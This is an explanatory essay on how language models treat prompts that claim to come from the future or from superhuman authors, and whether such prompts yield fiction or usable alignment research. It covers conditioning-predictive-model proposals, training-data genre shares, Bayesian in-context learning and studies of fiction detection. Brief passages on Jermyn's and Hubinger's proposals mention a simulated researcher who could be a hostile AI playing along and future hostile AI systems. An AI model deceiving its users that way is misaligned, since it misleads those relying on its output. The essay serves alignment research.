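# How language models interpret counterfactual, future-dated or implausible prompts as fiction

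## The proposal to prompt for research from the future

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It continues the opening of a recipe with ingredients and steps, and the opening of a court judgment with legal argument, because that is what tended to follow such openings in the documents its developers trained it on. Those documents include no real physics paper from 2045 and no real interview with a scientist abler than anyone who ever lived. A prompt that presents itself as either one looks a lot like science fiction, and somewhat like a hoax or parody, so the model may imitate those genres instead of doing any physics.

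This became a practical question in 2022, when several AI safety researchers suggested using such prompts to obtain research that nobody had done yet.

### What a model does with a prompt

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in web pages, books and other documents. During training, the model receives part of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. To generate text, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *prompt* is the text it starts from.

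A base model has no separate channel for instructions. If someone types in a question, the model continues it as the start of a document. The continuation might be an answer, or it might be more questions if the first one looked like part of an exam.

The model usually isn't given any information about whether a document is true, who wrote it or when. It has to estimate these things from the text, and the estimate helps it predict the next words, since a fairy tale and a police report continue differently. *Genre inference* is a convenient name for this implicit judgement about the kind of document. Saying that a model "reads" a prompt as fiction is shorthand for saying that its probabilities shift toward the words that would come next in a story.

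The chat systems that most people use have also gone through *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train the model on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning to make some responses more probable, such as those that human raters preferred or that passed an automatic check. After this, a request for a paper from 2045 resembles an instruction from a user, and post-training has strongly shaped how the model responds to instructions. It may comply, point out that 2045 has not happened yet, or offer speculation labeled as such.

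It is an open question how far chat models still work by predicting how a document would continue. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think it plausible that many models still work as predictors after fine-tuning. They are unsure that this is the best description, especially for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Findings about base models therefore need to be tested again on chat models before being applied to them. The same caution applies to the argument about research from the future, which was first made about pure text predictors.

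Developers also have to stop collecting text at some point. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which little or none of its training text was written. This date is blurry because a developer can train a model on text up to 2021 and then fine-tune it on text from 2022. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to argue that a model could reasonably allow for the possibility of text from after its main training data ends.

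A *future-dated prompt* appears to have been written after the model's training cutoff. An accurate newspaper article from last week is therefore future-dated for any model whose training text ends earlier. The training data contains plenty of factual text about 2050, such as climate projections, but any document in it dated 2050 was written before the cutoff, so its date is either invented or a typo.

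### The proposal

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many of those who work on it fear that the solution will come too late, which is why prompting a language model for research from the future appealed. The rough reasoning was that a model needs some grasp of whatever produces a text to predict it well, including the people who write it and the world they are reacting to. On this reasoning, a good enough predictor given the first lines of a document that only a successful research programme could have produced would have to work out the rest.

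In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) worked through the idea for an idealised model. He assumed that the model represents the world well whatever it is conditioned on. ("Conditioning" on something means asking what is probable given that it holds.) He also stipulated that the model could write a paper containing new mathematics. Jermyn's prompts have two parts, a list of observations about the world and the beginning of a text. In the basic version, the list is empty and the text introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who is about to answer an interviewer's questions. This is a *superior-author prompt*, which attributes the text to an author more capable than any in the training data.

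Jermyn noted that the prompt leaves open who Alice is. She could be the brilliant and helpful researcher she appears to be, or a hostile AI playing along, which is the possibility most of the post discusses. She could also be what Jermyn calls Confused Alice, a person who is merely overconfident in believing that she is the world's best alignment researcher.

To make Confused Alice less likely, Jermyn adds evidence of ability to the prompt, starting with 132 theorems and Alice's proofs of them. These only show that she can handle problems as hard as those humans have already solved. In a second version, she claims solutions to 47 open problems, confirmed by three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers. The person writing this version doesn't need to know the proofs but also hasn't seen them, so Jermyn suggests opening the interview by asking Alice for a few and checking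 them.

Jermyn's most ambitious prompt describes an alternative history in which humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and spends 2% of its income on alignment. In the year 4000, with these policies still in place, researchers publish a textbook that explains how to align superhuman AI, and others spend another century verifying it. The prompt ends by introducing the textbook's contents, which the model is meant to supply. Jermyn would sample several such textbooks from slightly different histories and check them against one another. He worries, though, that the proposal relies heavily on the assumption that the model stays accurate under any conditioning, and that most of these uses look much less plausible without it.

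Later the same year, Jozdien (2022) gave a more general account in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, written under Hubinger's mentorship.

On this account, a prompt describes a possible property of the world, and the model samples from the likely worlds that have it. If the prompt introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, a powerful model would infer how society had changed by then. It would even infer how long before the impact the broadcast must have aired if communications were about to fail.

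Part of the proposal's appeal was safety. Such a model ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a goal, so a prompt about acquiring a lot of paperclips yields somebody buying paperclips in a shop. Jozdien also expected the prompts to produce real research, reasoning that the training data already holds the information that makes up an alignment researcher and that the remaining task is to extract it. At the limit of capability, a model could simulate a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher.

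The asteroid example is awkward because last broadcasts of this sort exist only in disaster novels and films. Jozdien asks whether the distribution of text might differ from the distribution of events in the world, but guesses that this won't be a huge issue because alignment research is probably not so different from the mathematics problems that models could already do. But the training data contains many mathematics problems with correct solutions and no real alignment textbooks from the year 4000.

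The version that specifies a date comes from a paper led by Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic. Its example is to condition a model on what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, in 2050. To answer, the model would have to infer a plausible course of events up to then and predict what researchers would most likely have written by that point.

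They also describe a limitation that is easy to miss in Jermyn's two-part prompts. They compare a model's training data to the view through a camera, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events lead to text on the internet and developers then gather and filter that text. A prompt can only give the model information about what the camera shows. It can condition a real language model on a text which says that seven researchers confirmed Alice's proofs, but not on the fact that they did, and people can write that sentence for many reasons.

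Hubinger and colleagues then ask whether a model would predict the future or instead simulate a *counterfactual present*, a version of today's world in which the prompt's claim is true. A model trained only on past text could assign a higher probability to somebody having solved alignment now than to its data including a document from 2050. However, the training text spans many years, so the model shouldn't treat text from later years as very improbable. The researchers' best guess was that models of the time mostly simulated counterfactual presents, and small informal tests led them to believe, weakly, that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

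They did not think this ruled out the proposal. The real future might contain hostile AI systems, and we would not want a faithful prediction of what such a system would write. Fewer of these systems exist in the present, but a model predicting present-day text is limited to what people could plausibly do now. If a prompt asks for much more, the model may produce a failed attempt or infer a very strange explanation of how the document came about.

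### The objection from fiction

A user might prompt a model with "a post from a researcher in 2050", set on a forum where people discuss AI. The user hopes the model will treat this as a real forum post and write something technical and factual that extends current trends to 2050. But the model can just as well interpret the prompt as the opening of a story. The text would then follow the conventions of fiction, and the discovery in the post would have to suit the plot but need not be true.

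The training data supports the second reading. Everyone who wrote under such a heading did so before the cutoff and could only imagine what a researcher in 2050 would write. A model that imitates them well will produce research as someone today imagines it, but the prompt was meant to get past what people today can think of. Superior-author prompts have the same problem. If humans wrote the superintelligent machines' speeches in the training data, a model that continues such a speech is imitating a human who pretends to be a superintelligent machine.

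Defenders of the proposal can fairly reply that prompts hold a lot of context. Enough of the right context might lead a model to interpret the prompt as factual and continue to do so. For dates, I find no decisive argument against this.

 

The forum holds posts from many years, so a model could learn how they change over time and extend the trend to future posts. But Jermyn's patient civilisation banned fast chips in 2000, and all the training text comes from a world without that ban, so it contains no variation from which a model could learn how people in that civilisation would write. Novels set in alternative histories don't provide that variation, because their authors also live in a world without the ban.

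Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious attempt to extract knowledge from a model but would also make a very good April Fools' post. They class the problem as a minor challenge, meaning that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and propose supplying more evidence of authenticity or training models on text labelled with its true date and source. Even a well-made parody is useless to someone who wants the textbook, though, and they concede that fiction is a very likely result if the model predicts a present-day document that fits the description.

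### Three separate claims

The objection runs together three claims, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that models detect an implausible frame. This requires only that a model's output or internal activity differ between a paper dated 2045 and the same paper dated 2019. A model could meet that standard without being more likely to interpret the paper as fiction. It might treat the date as a typo, or continue the text as the work of a sincere crank, much like Confused Alice.

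A stronger claim is that models treat the frame as fiction, so that the continuation takes on the conventions of stories, hoaxes or parodies. Asking a model whether a text is authentic gives only indirect evidence on this, because a model can label a document as invented and still continue it in the style of a journal article.

The proposal's success depends on whether a model writes worse research when it treats the prompt as fiction. It may not, since a novelist who knows number theory can give a character a valid proof, and a model might do the same. A bad proof under a heading dated 2045 is weak evidence that fiction is the cause, because the model may be unable to find a good proof under any heading. A better test is to compare it with what the same model writes about the same problem when the prompt looks ordinary.

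## How the framing of a prompt selects a genre

The objection that models read future-dated prompts as fiction rests on the premise that nearly all the future-dated text in their training data is made up. This is broadly right, but the exceptions include a lot of serious writing about the future, as well as genuine papers that carry a wrong date. The misdated papers matter more than one would expect from their number.

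### Text about the future and text from the future

Climate and population projections describe the future but carry their date of writing. A prompt that opens "We project that by 2045 the world's population" is therefore unlikely to lead a model to write a story.

A text from the future is dated in the future and treats the years before that date as history, so it often uses the past tense where a projection would use the future tense. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) count events when they measure how much storytelling web text contains, and they exclude hypothetical and future events. By their definition, "sea walls failed in 2040" contains an event, but "sea walls will fail in 2040" does not. A projection rewritten as a report from 2045 therefore looks more like a narrative, though news reports and histories also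 describe past events.

Novelists have long imitated non-fiction from the future. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) opens with a preface dated Boston, 26 December 2000. Chapters of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951) begin with extracts from the 116th edition of an *Encyclopedia Galactica*. Michael Young, a sociologist, wrote *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) as a sociological essay from 2034.

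A short piece that the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published in *Nature* in 2000 is probably the closest match for a prompt that presents a scientific paper from the future. It is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. Human scientists in it no longer do original research and instead try to interpret the discoveries of "metahumans", whose work they can barely follow. The training data may well include this piece, which is fiction even though it appeared in a highly respected journal. Someone who wants a model to take a paper from 2045 seriously might add a journal's name and a dry tone, but fiction writers rely on both to make their stories convincing.

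Some authors make a serious argument by writing as if from the future. "The Origins of the American Military Coup of 2012", which the American military lawyer Charles Dunlap published in the US Army War College's journal in 1992, is written as a letter from an officer imprisoned after the coup. *The Collapse of Western Civilization* (2014), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is written as the work of a historian in 2393 who looks back on climate change. Both contain real analysis, but it is based on what was known when they were written.

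Hoaxes seldom need a future date to be recognizable as fiction, because an impossible claim is enough. For April Fools' Day 2020, two physicists posted a paper announcing that they had solved the long-standing problem of room-temperature superconductivity by cooling the room. Its title, abstract and style would suit a real announcement, so a prompt that presents a spectacular result in a sober format resembles it fairly closely.

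Two of the dates above have already passed. A model trained on recent text may have seen both Dunlap's imagined 2012 and many real documents from 2012, and it could learn from such pairs how much invented futures tend to differ from what happened. It can't make that comparison for 2045, because its training data contains only invented accounts of that year.

Genuine documents sometimes carry future dates because of mistakes or publishing conventions. An author may type 2052 for 2025, or scanning software may turn 1945 into 2045. Magazines and journals also date their issues weeks or months ahead of publication, so a model whose training data stops in November may have seen real articles dated the following January, though its training data includes no genuine text from twenty years later.

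### How much of the training data is fiction

Fiction makes up a small share of web text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 formats. A large language model labelled some of the pages in the 200-billion-token sample, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. Creative writing, which included short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the sample. Academic writing made up 2.7%, and personal blogs, the largest format, made up 22.9%.

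*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that 33 million of the about 3.89 billion documents in OLMo 3's publicly released training data are labelled "Literature". That is under 1%, and the label includes non-fiction.

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. They also write that OpenAI trained the first GPT on a collection of about seven thousand novels, and that Google trained BERT on the same collection and Wikipedia.

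None of these studies counts documents with a future date. The format list in *Organize the Web* has no such category, and a mock paper dated 2045 could fall under either creative or academic writing. The best version of the classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of the pages whose format the large model was confident about, so its errors would outnumber the real examples of a category this rare. Johnson and colleagues score how firmly a passage places the reader in a particular time, but the score doesn't show whether that time is in the future. They also measure narrative rather than fiction, and one of their example passages, about someone's nerves at a job interview, could easily be true.

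The heading is already in a model's context when it continues the text, so the share of fiction among documents with similar headings matters more than the share of fiction overall. Fiction could make up 2% of the web but nearly all documents dated 2045.

A genre's overall share of the training data still has some influence, and developers control that share. Suppose, for illustration, that a page of creative writing is 100 times as likely as a page of academic writing to have a future date at the top. If each genre's share of documents equals the share of tokens that Wettig and colleagues report, the odds that a page with such a date is creative rather than academic are 100 × 1.9 ÷ 2.7, or about 70 to 1.

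Developers usually filter web text before training on it. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects pages for their educational value, lowers creative writing to 1.3% and raises academic writing to 9.7%. The odds fall to about 13 to 1. Another filter, DCLM-fasttext, favours pages that resemble a reference set made mostly of conversations with GPT-4. It raises creative writing to 5.4% and academic writing to 4.9%, and the odds rise to about 110 to 1. The same heading could thus be eight times as suggestive of fiction for one model as for another, before anyone has written a prompt. (A filter might of course treat future-dated pages differently from the rest of their format, which these figures can't show.)

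### From the heading to the continuation

The step from a heading to a continuation has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation and g a genre. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(g | x) · p(y | g, x),

where the sum runs over all genres. The term p(g | x) is the probability that a document beginning with this prompt belongs to genre g. The term p(y | g, x) is the probability that a document of that genre, having begun this way, goes on with y. The prediction is an average over genres, weighted by how probable each one is.

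Bayes' rule gives each genre g a weight p(g | x) proportional to p(g) · p(x | g), which is how common the genre is multiplied by how often documents of that genre begin like the prompt x. Even if only one document in a million is a hoax about superconductors, a hoax can be more probable than a real paper if hoaxes open in the prompt's exact style far more often than real papers do.

A prompt affects both how likely the document is to be a story and what the story would contain if it were one. People easily overlook the second effect. A prompt full of equations makes a story less likely, but if the document is a novel with two pages of algebra, the next pages will probably keep following a mathematician character for a while.

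Each token the model adds becomes part of the text it conditions on, so the probability of each genre shifts as the text grows. Suppose a heading leaves a 60% chance of fiction. The model will write a story in about 60 runs out of 100, rather than a text that is 60% story in every run. Once a run contains a line of dialogue, fiction becomes far more probable for the rest of that run. A few early tokens, drawn partly by chance, can determine the genre of everything after them, so a single sample is poor evidence of how a model interprets a prompt.

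The formula follows from the rules of probability whatever the genres are, so it is not evidence that a model contains a list of genres or calculates anything like these weights. Showing that would require a theory of what the network learns, and ideally an experiment.

### Bayesian inference inside a language model

The best-known theory of this kind concerns *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from lists like this one.

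Their explanation begins with ordinary documents, such as an encyclopedia biography, which tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and keeps to that pattern. A model that infers the pattern from the first sentences will predict the later ones better, so training favours models that do. The researchers call the pattern a latent *concept*, meaning that no word in the document states it. Given a list of names and nationalities, the model infers the concept that the examples share and continues the list accordingly. Their equation is the formula above with "concept" in place of "genre".

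The proof assumes an artificial world in which a concept is drawn at random for each document and a hidden Markov model then produces the words. The model moves between unseen states according to fixed probabilities set by the concept, and emits a token at each step. The prompt consists of n examples that share one concept, with a separator between them.

The proof uses the ratio of the probability that each rival concept gives the prompt to the probability that the right concept gives it. If each example shrinks this ratio by a roughly constant factor, the ratio shrinks exponentially in n, the number of examples. The rivals' terms in the sum soon become negligible, and the prediction then comes from the right concept alone.

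The proof can hold even for odd prompts, because it depends only on how improbable a prompt is under one concept relative to another. Real biographies almost never follow the word "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of this kind is improbable under every concept. Inference still succeeds as long as each example provides more information about the concept than the odd joins between examples remove. For the same reason, a paper dated 2045 need not confuse a model merely by being improbable, because the model will assign it to the genre under which it is least improbable.

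The team then tested the theory on a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, built from five concepts. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and an older type called LSTMs. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. This ability did not appear when the researchers trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, or when they trained on random sequences that included every possible transition between tokens. So the mixture of concepts seems to matter, as the theory predicts.

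In their last variation, they gave a transformer prompts built from five concepts that were absent from its training data, and in-context learning failed. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts in the training data, so it does not cover a genuine paper from 2045, which falls outside that family.

The small models also deviated from ideal inference in some cases. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, though independent examples should provide about the same evidence in any order. In some settings a model did better with no examples than with a few, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unusual structure interfered with its predictions at first. A user who adds a lot of evidence to a prompt could see similar effects.

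This setting differs considerably from a real language model reading a fake journal. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, and it concerns short answers, not whole papers. Hidden Markov models also produce much simpler text than people do. Treating genre as one of the latent concepts is a natural extension, but the experiments did not test it.

Later work has partly closed the gap. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie's team with the first Bayesian interpretation and describes a later analysis that drops the restrictive assumptions. It also reports that transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and handled classes of mathematical function absent from their training, which suggests that models don't always fail on new concepts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends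 the Bayesian account, in which models infer latent concepts, to large models in practical use.

Post-training can also shift a chat model's output far from the proportions in any corpus. Hamilton and Mimno asked four current chat models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in published novels. The researchers could check OLMo 3's training data and found that the 11 words were rare in its web text. Even among the stories used in its post-training, under 4% contained any of them.

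These models were told to write a story, so the result concerns what they write within a genre, not how they choose one. Still, the proportion of fiction in a corpus is not a reliable guide to the proportion in a chat model's output. The formula can describe that output, but its terms have to come from tests of the model.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model's training data contains 100 documents headed as research papers from 2045. None is actually from 2045, as 60 are fiction, 20 are hoaxes or parodies, 15 are ordinary papers with the wrong date and 5 are scenarios. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but how they interact does not depend on their exact values.

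Given only the heading, a good predictor of this data would write fiction about 60% of the time. The user then adds several pages of competent mathematics. Stories rarely contain such pages, so we assume they appear in 0.2% of fiction. We assume the same rate for scenarios, 1% for hoaxes, which mathematicians sometimes write, and 50% for ordinary papers with a wrong date.

Updating the shares means multiplying each one by its chance and dividing by the total. For the misdated papers, the product is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. For the other three kinds, the products are 0.0012, 0.002 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.0033 and bring the total to 0.0783. The probability of a misdated paper is therefore 0.075 ÷ 0.0783, or about 96%.

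If a future-dated prompt doesn't read as fiction, the most probable explanation is that somebody in, say, 2025 wrote a normal paper and got the date wrong. A good continuation is then a normal paper from 2025, and the date has no effect on its content. Such a paper may be useful, but the user could have gotten it with the correct date.

The conclusion holds even if the numbers change a lot, because competent technical text is much more common in papers than in anything else. If only 1 of the 100 documents is a misdated paper, and 95 are fiction, 3 are hoaxes and 1 is a scenario, the mathematics still raises the probability of a misdated paper to about 69%. With the original shares, but with fiction 25 times as likely to contain good mathematics as first assumed, the probability is 70%.

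A user could try to rule out the typo by adding a reference list of forty papers dated 2035 to 2044, which an author who mistyped one date would not cite. Suppose that the probability of such a list is 0.5 in fiction and scenarios, 0.3 in hoaxes and 0.0001 in misdated papers, and that the list and the mathematics are independent within each kind of document.

| Kind of document | Share given the heading | Chance of the mathematics | Share given heading and mathematics | Chance of the future references | Share given all three |
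|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 60% | 0.002 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 47.7% |
| Hoax or parody | 20% | 0.01 | 2.6% | 0.3 | 47.7% |
| Misdated ordinary paper | 15% | 0.5 | 95.8% | 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| Scenario | 5% | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| Genuine paper from 2045 | 0% | – | 0% | – | 0% |

The references reverse the effect of the mathematics. They bring the combined probability of fiction and hoaxes back above 95%, although these are now an unusual sort of fiction and hoax that contains good mathematics. To a human reader, each addition makes the prompt look more like a real paper from 2045. But the model in this example gives that explanation a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so the additions only shift probability among the wrong explanations.

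The outcome changes if the model gives some weight to documents that its corpus could not contain. Suppose it treats one paper in 1,000 under such a heading as genuine, and that a genuine paper has a 0.5 chance of containing the mathematics and a 0.5 chance of containing the references. If the prompt includes both, the probability that the paper is genuine rises to about 17%. If the initial weight is one in 100, it rises to about 67%. Whether the prompt succeeds therefore depends on the initial weight, which the user cannot see and nobody could find by counting documents in the training data.

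Without the references, an initial weight of one in 100 rises to only about 6%. More mathematics of the same quality would not raise it further, because misdated papers and genuine ones contain such mathematics equally often in this example. Mathematics that nobody could have written before 2045 would distinguish them immediately, but a user who had it would have little need for the model.

### A predicted future or a counterfactual present

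How a model interprets a paper dated 2045 depends on how much weight it gives the bottom row of the table. If it gives the row no weight, it has to explain the paper as something that could exist on today's internet, so it simulates a counterfactual present in which a novelist, a prankster or a careless typist produced the text. If it gives the row enough weight, it can treat the paper as written in 2045 and try to predict what that year is like.

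Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model has to estimate when the collection of its training data stopped. The weight it gives the row depends on that estimate. If the model has learned a strict cutoff, no prompt will make it give later dates any probability. If it has learned only that most documents come from certain years, it will still give later years some probability.

That probability presumably falls as the date moves further past the cutoff. The training data could include a news report from a month after the cutoff if collection ran slightly longer than it seemed to, and publishing dates already blur the boundary by about that much. It could include a paper from 2045 only if collection ran for another twenty years. We might therefore learn little about distant dates from a result about near ones.

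A model could assign probability to a kind of document absent from its training data by combining parts that are present. The data includes genuine papers from 1995, 2005 and 2015, and it includes the date 2045. If the model represents a document's type and date separately, it can combine "genuine paper" with "2045" even though the two never occurred together. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar way around the failure on new concepts. A concept might split into semantics and syntax, and a model that had learned general operations such as copying or reordering could then handle pairings absent from its training data.

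However, training can also have the opposite effect. Every document dated 2045 in the corpus is invented or mistaken, so a model predicts those documents better if it learns that such dates never appear on genuine work. Only those documents teach this directly, so if they are rare, the model may learn it only weakly, and its habit of combining dates with document types may have more influence. I know of no argument that settles which effect is stronger, and it could differ from model to model.

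The counterfactual present a model selects depends on the information it has. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt in which Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family. A model with information that he grew up there might instead infer that there was an earthquake. In each case, the model infers the least improbable explanation for the text. For a paper dated 2045, a very plausible explanation is that somebody made it up.

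A counterfactual prompt reads less obviously as fiction without a future date. If a paper dated before the model's training cutoff claims to prove a famous conjecture, it could be genuine, because people do sometimes prove famous conjectures. Andrew Wiles, for example, published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Most papers that make such claims are wrong, though, so the main alternative to a real proof is now a sincere mistake. Good mathematics in the opening pages makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Wiles's first version, which he announced in 1993, contained a serious gap that took him and Richard Taylor more than a year to repair.

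Framing a prompt as present-day human writing limits the model to what people today could plausibly do, even when the model could do better. If the user insists on more, the model may treat the text as written by an AI or as only a prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues allow for a milder outcome, in which the model infers that the rest of the world differs too. It would then treat unusually good alignment research as evidence that the whole field is more advanced, which would limit how strange its explanation has to be. This would also serve part of the future date's purpose, since a field ten years ahead in 2025 could produce much the same papers as an ordinary field in 2035. But the model would still have to work out what those ten years of research had found.

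## How well models recognise fiction, implausibility and future events

The argument so far depends on a model being able to estimate from a text what kind of document it is. Fiction and non-fiction must differ in their wording for a model to do this without explicit clues, such as an odd date.

### The signal in the text

Fiction is easy to detect, even with algorithms far simpler than a language model. Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, sorted English texts using only the frequency of 40 broad kinds of word, such as nouns for body parts and verbs of motion.

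They report F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of texts labelled fiction that are fiction, and recall (R), the share of the fiction that the classifier finds. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), so a low value of either lowers the score. A classifier that labels everything fiction has perfect recall, but on a test set that is half fiction its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

F1 was 0.89 for pages from a historical library collection, 0.97 for contemporary books and above 0.99 for fan fiction and folk tales. Piper and Zhou also trained BERT, a small language model, on short passages from contemporary books. It scored 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five-sentence passages. The best clues to fiction were mostly verbs of perception and words for the body, since stories often describe characters looking at things and mention their eyes and hands.

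A fake research paper contains few of the words typical of fiction. Piper and Zhou tested a similar case by asking GPT-4 for 100 made-up stories with many historical dates, social groups instead of individual characters, and no descriptions of bodies. A classifier trained on contemporary books labelled every story non-fiction. When folk tales replaced the contemporary fiction in its training data, it labelled nearly all the stories fiction. Piper and Zhou conclude that disguised fiction can be detected with the right training data. However, the test contained only made-up stories, so the second classifier might also have labelled a genuine history written by GPT-4 as fiction.

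Style alone is also a weak guide when fiction is rare. Half of the five-sentence passages were fiction. If only 2% had been, roughly the share of creative writing in web text, the same error rates would mean that about six nonfiction passages were mislabelled as fiction for every story correctly identified.

### Naming the genre

Language models can identify a novel's genre from a single sentence more often than chance. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, gave two models sentences of 20 to 50 words from 30 novels and asked them to choose between fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. Without any training on the task, Llama-3-8B was right 56.9% of the time and Flan-T5-XL 44.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

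Llama may have recognised some of the books, since it named the right author for 42% of the sentences when the researchers asked for that instead. Flan-T5-XL named the right author for only four of 1,800, so its score probably reflects style and subject matter. The test measures how well models distinguish kinds of fiction, not whether they can distinguish fiction from fact, because every sentence came from a novel.

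In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked nine models whether 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories and fictional claims, were true. They worded the question about each statement in several ways, such as "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" No model was fully consistent. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user whether the user believed a statement was true or false.

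These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates don't describe current models. Still, a model's answer to a single question about whether a text is fictional may depend on how the question is worded.

Khatun and Brown also asked four of the models for stories in which a given statement was true. Every story based on a fictional claim followed the same plot, which started with the claim being false, as in the real world, and then had somebody discover that it was true. For example, unicorns do not exist until an explorer finds one deep in the jungle.

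### Answering questions about invented concepts

A model can recognise that something is invented and still treat it as real. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instructed 13 chat models to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects, presenting each concept as real and widely accepted. The models then answered one another's questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote one question asking how "Quantum Resonance Voting" affected turnout in the 2028 US presidential election. The answer it marked as correct was that turnout rose dramatically because people could vote in several parallel universes at once.

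The models chose the marked answer 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In another version, a model first wrote a textbook paragraph about its invented concept and then a question based on that paragraph. The answering models saw only the question, but they chose the marked answer 86% of the time.

Some of this success came from superficial clues. In the second version, the marked answer was the longest option in over half of most models' questions. But that clue was too weak to explain 86%, and three AI researchers who tried a sample of the questions did much worse than the models. The base models of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the chat versions, so the ability doesn't depend on post-training. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect the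 training text explains the difference.

Zhou and colleagues used two tests to see whether the models recognised that the concepts were invented. In one, they added a fifth option to each question, saying that the question had no answer because the concept does not exist. In the other, they showed the models the textbook paragraphs and asked whether each one described a real concept. The models said the concepts were not real much more often than they chose the fifth option. The researchers conclude that models can often identify an invention when asked directly but fail to use this knowledge when answering questions.

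The two tasks call for different predictions. When someone asks whether a concept is real, the model has to predict a verdict on that, whereas after an exam question it has to predict a letter. Knowing that the concept is invented helps little with choosing among the first four options, because the question's author still had one of them in mind. People who know that Hogwarts is fictional can likewise answer a quiz about it. On this interpretation, a score of 86% shows that models are good at inferring what the author would mark as correct, but shows little about whether they take the concept to be real.

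The design of the tests could also explain part of the gap. The models saw a whole paragraph in one test and only a question in the other. All the paragraphs were invented, so a model that tended to reject everything would have scored well.

Invented context seems to make models less likely to object. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the standalone questions but 87% of those based on a paragraph, even though it never saw the paragraph. Newer models may object more often, so these rates may be out of date. But a model that continues a paper dated 2045 without objecting does not necessarily believe the paper is real.

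### Possible and impossible events

The content of a claim can also make a document look invented. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of short event descriptions, varying only the ending within each set. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and "chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable because the phrase makes no sense in any world.

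One test is whether a model assigns a lower probability to impossible sentences than to improbable ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that models often fail this test when the impossible sentence suits the topic better. For example, it would be unusual for a traveler to fund scientific research and impossible for a microscope to do so, but "microscope" is the more natural word in a sentence about science. On the hardest pairs of this kind, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

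The information may still be present inside the model. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, for example one probable and one impossible, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. In that example, they subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the probable one's and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a direction from "impossible" to "probable". To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

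In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories tested, and they also handled the microscope problem. Results for smaller models were mixed. Adding the directions to the activations of two models while they generated text made the continuations less plausible, which is preliminary evidence that the directions affect what models write.

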